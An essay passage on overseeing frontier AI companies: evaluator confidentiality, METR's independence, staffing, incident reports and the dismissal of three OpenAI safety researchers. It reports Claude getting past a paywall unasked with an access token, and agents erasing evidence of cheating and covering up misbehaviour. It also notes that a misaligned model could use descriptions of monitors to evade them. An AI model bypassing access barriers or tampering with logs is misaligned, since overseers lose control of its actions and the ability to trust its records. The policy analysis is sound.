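Most oversight doesn't require publication. An auditor can confirm that a company monitored a training run without learning how the new algorithm works. When evaluators need the details, they can restrict them to very few people. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only researchers who work directly on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a code name. The objection that oversight exposes a company's secrets is strongest against METR's measurements of acceleration, because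 the best evidence of how quickly a company's algorithms are improving also reveals a lot about the algorithms themselves.

An evaluator who visits several companies also becomes an attractive target for thieves. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so an intruder might learn about all five. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used a large amount of its credit. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security.

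The weights are easier to protect, because evaluators seldom need a copy. They can test a model on the company's computers, under the company's security, and leave with only their notes. This still gives a few more people access that they might misuse, so a law could require background checks like those for laboratory staff who handle select agents (dangerous pathogens and toxins). Details of the monitoring system also need protection, both from thieves and from the company's own models, because a misaligned model that found a description of the monitors could use it to avoid them.

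### Whether evaluators can be independent

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

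METR's recent work gives this criticism some support. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a job there and received an offer, which they declined. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

The need to stay on good terms with the companies has shaped METR's methods too. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR offered them a "silent exit option" to encourage them to take part. It decided which redactions were important enough to mention, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. However, it sent the companies a draft only a week before publication, to notify them and not to seek their approval.

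None of this shows that METR changed a conclusion to please a company. In November it found that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, which was unlikely to help a company that had just listed on the stock market. But METR could more easily be independent if it didn't have to ask for access. A law could guarantee access, have an agency choose and pay the evaluators, and make them wait a year or two before joining a company they had assessed. Government supervisors can also grow too close to a company, so it would be sensible to rotate both them and outside evaluators between companies.

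### Finding enough qualified people

METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. That was enough to study one difficult question at one company, but continuous oversight would take far more. Having six evaluators at each of ten frontier companies would require 60 people, and the EU AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 last summer.

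Sixty is not an impossible number. The harder part is finding people who understand frontier models well enough, because the companies want to hire them too and can pay more. In late 2025 METR (2025) was looking for around $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026, including risk assessment. The median OpenAI researcher's computing costs $2,400 a day at list prices. Over 250 working days:

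$2,400 × 250 = $600,000

METR's budget for a whole area of work would therefore cover computing for about eight such researchers. The companies that create the need for oversight could easily afford a fee that would pay for much more.

A regulator could also have ordinary auditors compare logs with reports, so that its scarce experts are free to judge the evaluations themselves. It would need good tests as well as access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes.

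### Incident reports

A regulator can learn from incident reports what has gone wrong in practice, which no plan or test can fully show. But the company must first notice the incident and then decide that it counts. According to an item on Bot Mutiny's site that cites Axios, Anthropic confirmed that Claude got round a paywall, without being asked to, to collect Georgia vote counts during an internal statistics project. Claude requested an access token and avoided the fee, but Anthropic says it didn't reach any individual voter's records. Nobody was hurt, so most reporting duties in current state laws would probably not apply. Yet getting past a barrier to finish a harmless task is a small-scale example of the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

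Regulators would learn more if companies also had to report near-misses. METR set a good example by publishing its own two, in which it had lost little but from which readers could still learn. The disadvantage is volume, since a company with thousands of agents might have hundreds of minor cases a month. It would therefore make sense to report serious cases individually and the rest as totals by type.

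A company may in good faith send the regulator an inaccurate incident report if its AI agents can edit the logs behind it. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to erase evidence of their cheating, and METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up misbehaviour. METR recommends that companies protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as their most important security systems.

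### The OpenAI dismissals

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its official channels, but they may lose their jobs for it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News reports the two sides' different accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

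OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and says it can't do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not give a more specific reason.

The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak reported being told that the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's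 near-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the company's rules allowed. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. Either way, other employees who are unsure what they're allowed to tell METR may decide it is safest to say less. The researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

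California's frontier AI law protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company. It does not list private evaluators such as METR among those recipients. An employee who gives METR information therefore depends for protection mainly on METR's agreement with the company and on how the company interprets its own policies.

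A law that relied on embedded evaluators would have to settle this in advance. It could state which information employees may always give an evaluator, such as safety test results and incident records, and which they need a manager's approval to share. It could protect anyone who stays within those limits. A company could still dismiss staff who leak secrets to a rival or the press, but it would have to notify the regulator before dismissing someone who had recently helped an evaluator. The regulator could then ask the company and the employee for the kinds of documents that the public has not seen in the OpenAI case.

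Whistleblowing has limits even with good protection. An employee may see only part of a project and misunderstand it, and protection does little for someone who doesn't realise that anything is wrong. Potential whistleblowers also become scarcer as AI does more of the research. Philip Smith could testify about invented data at Industrial Bio-Test because he had helped to produce the records. If agents run the experiments and write up the results, investigators may have only the logs, with no such witness to question.
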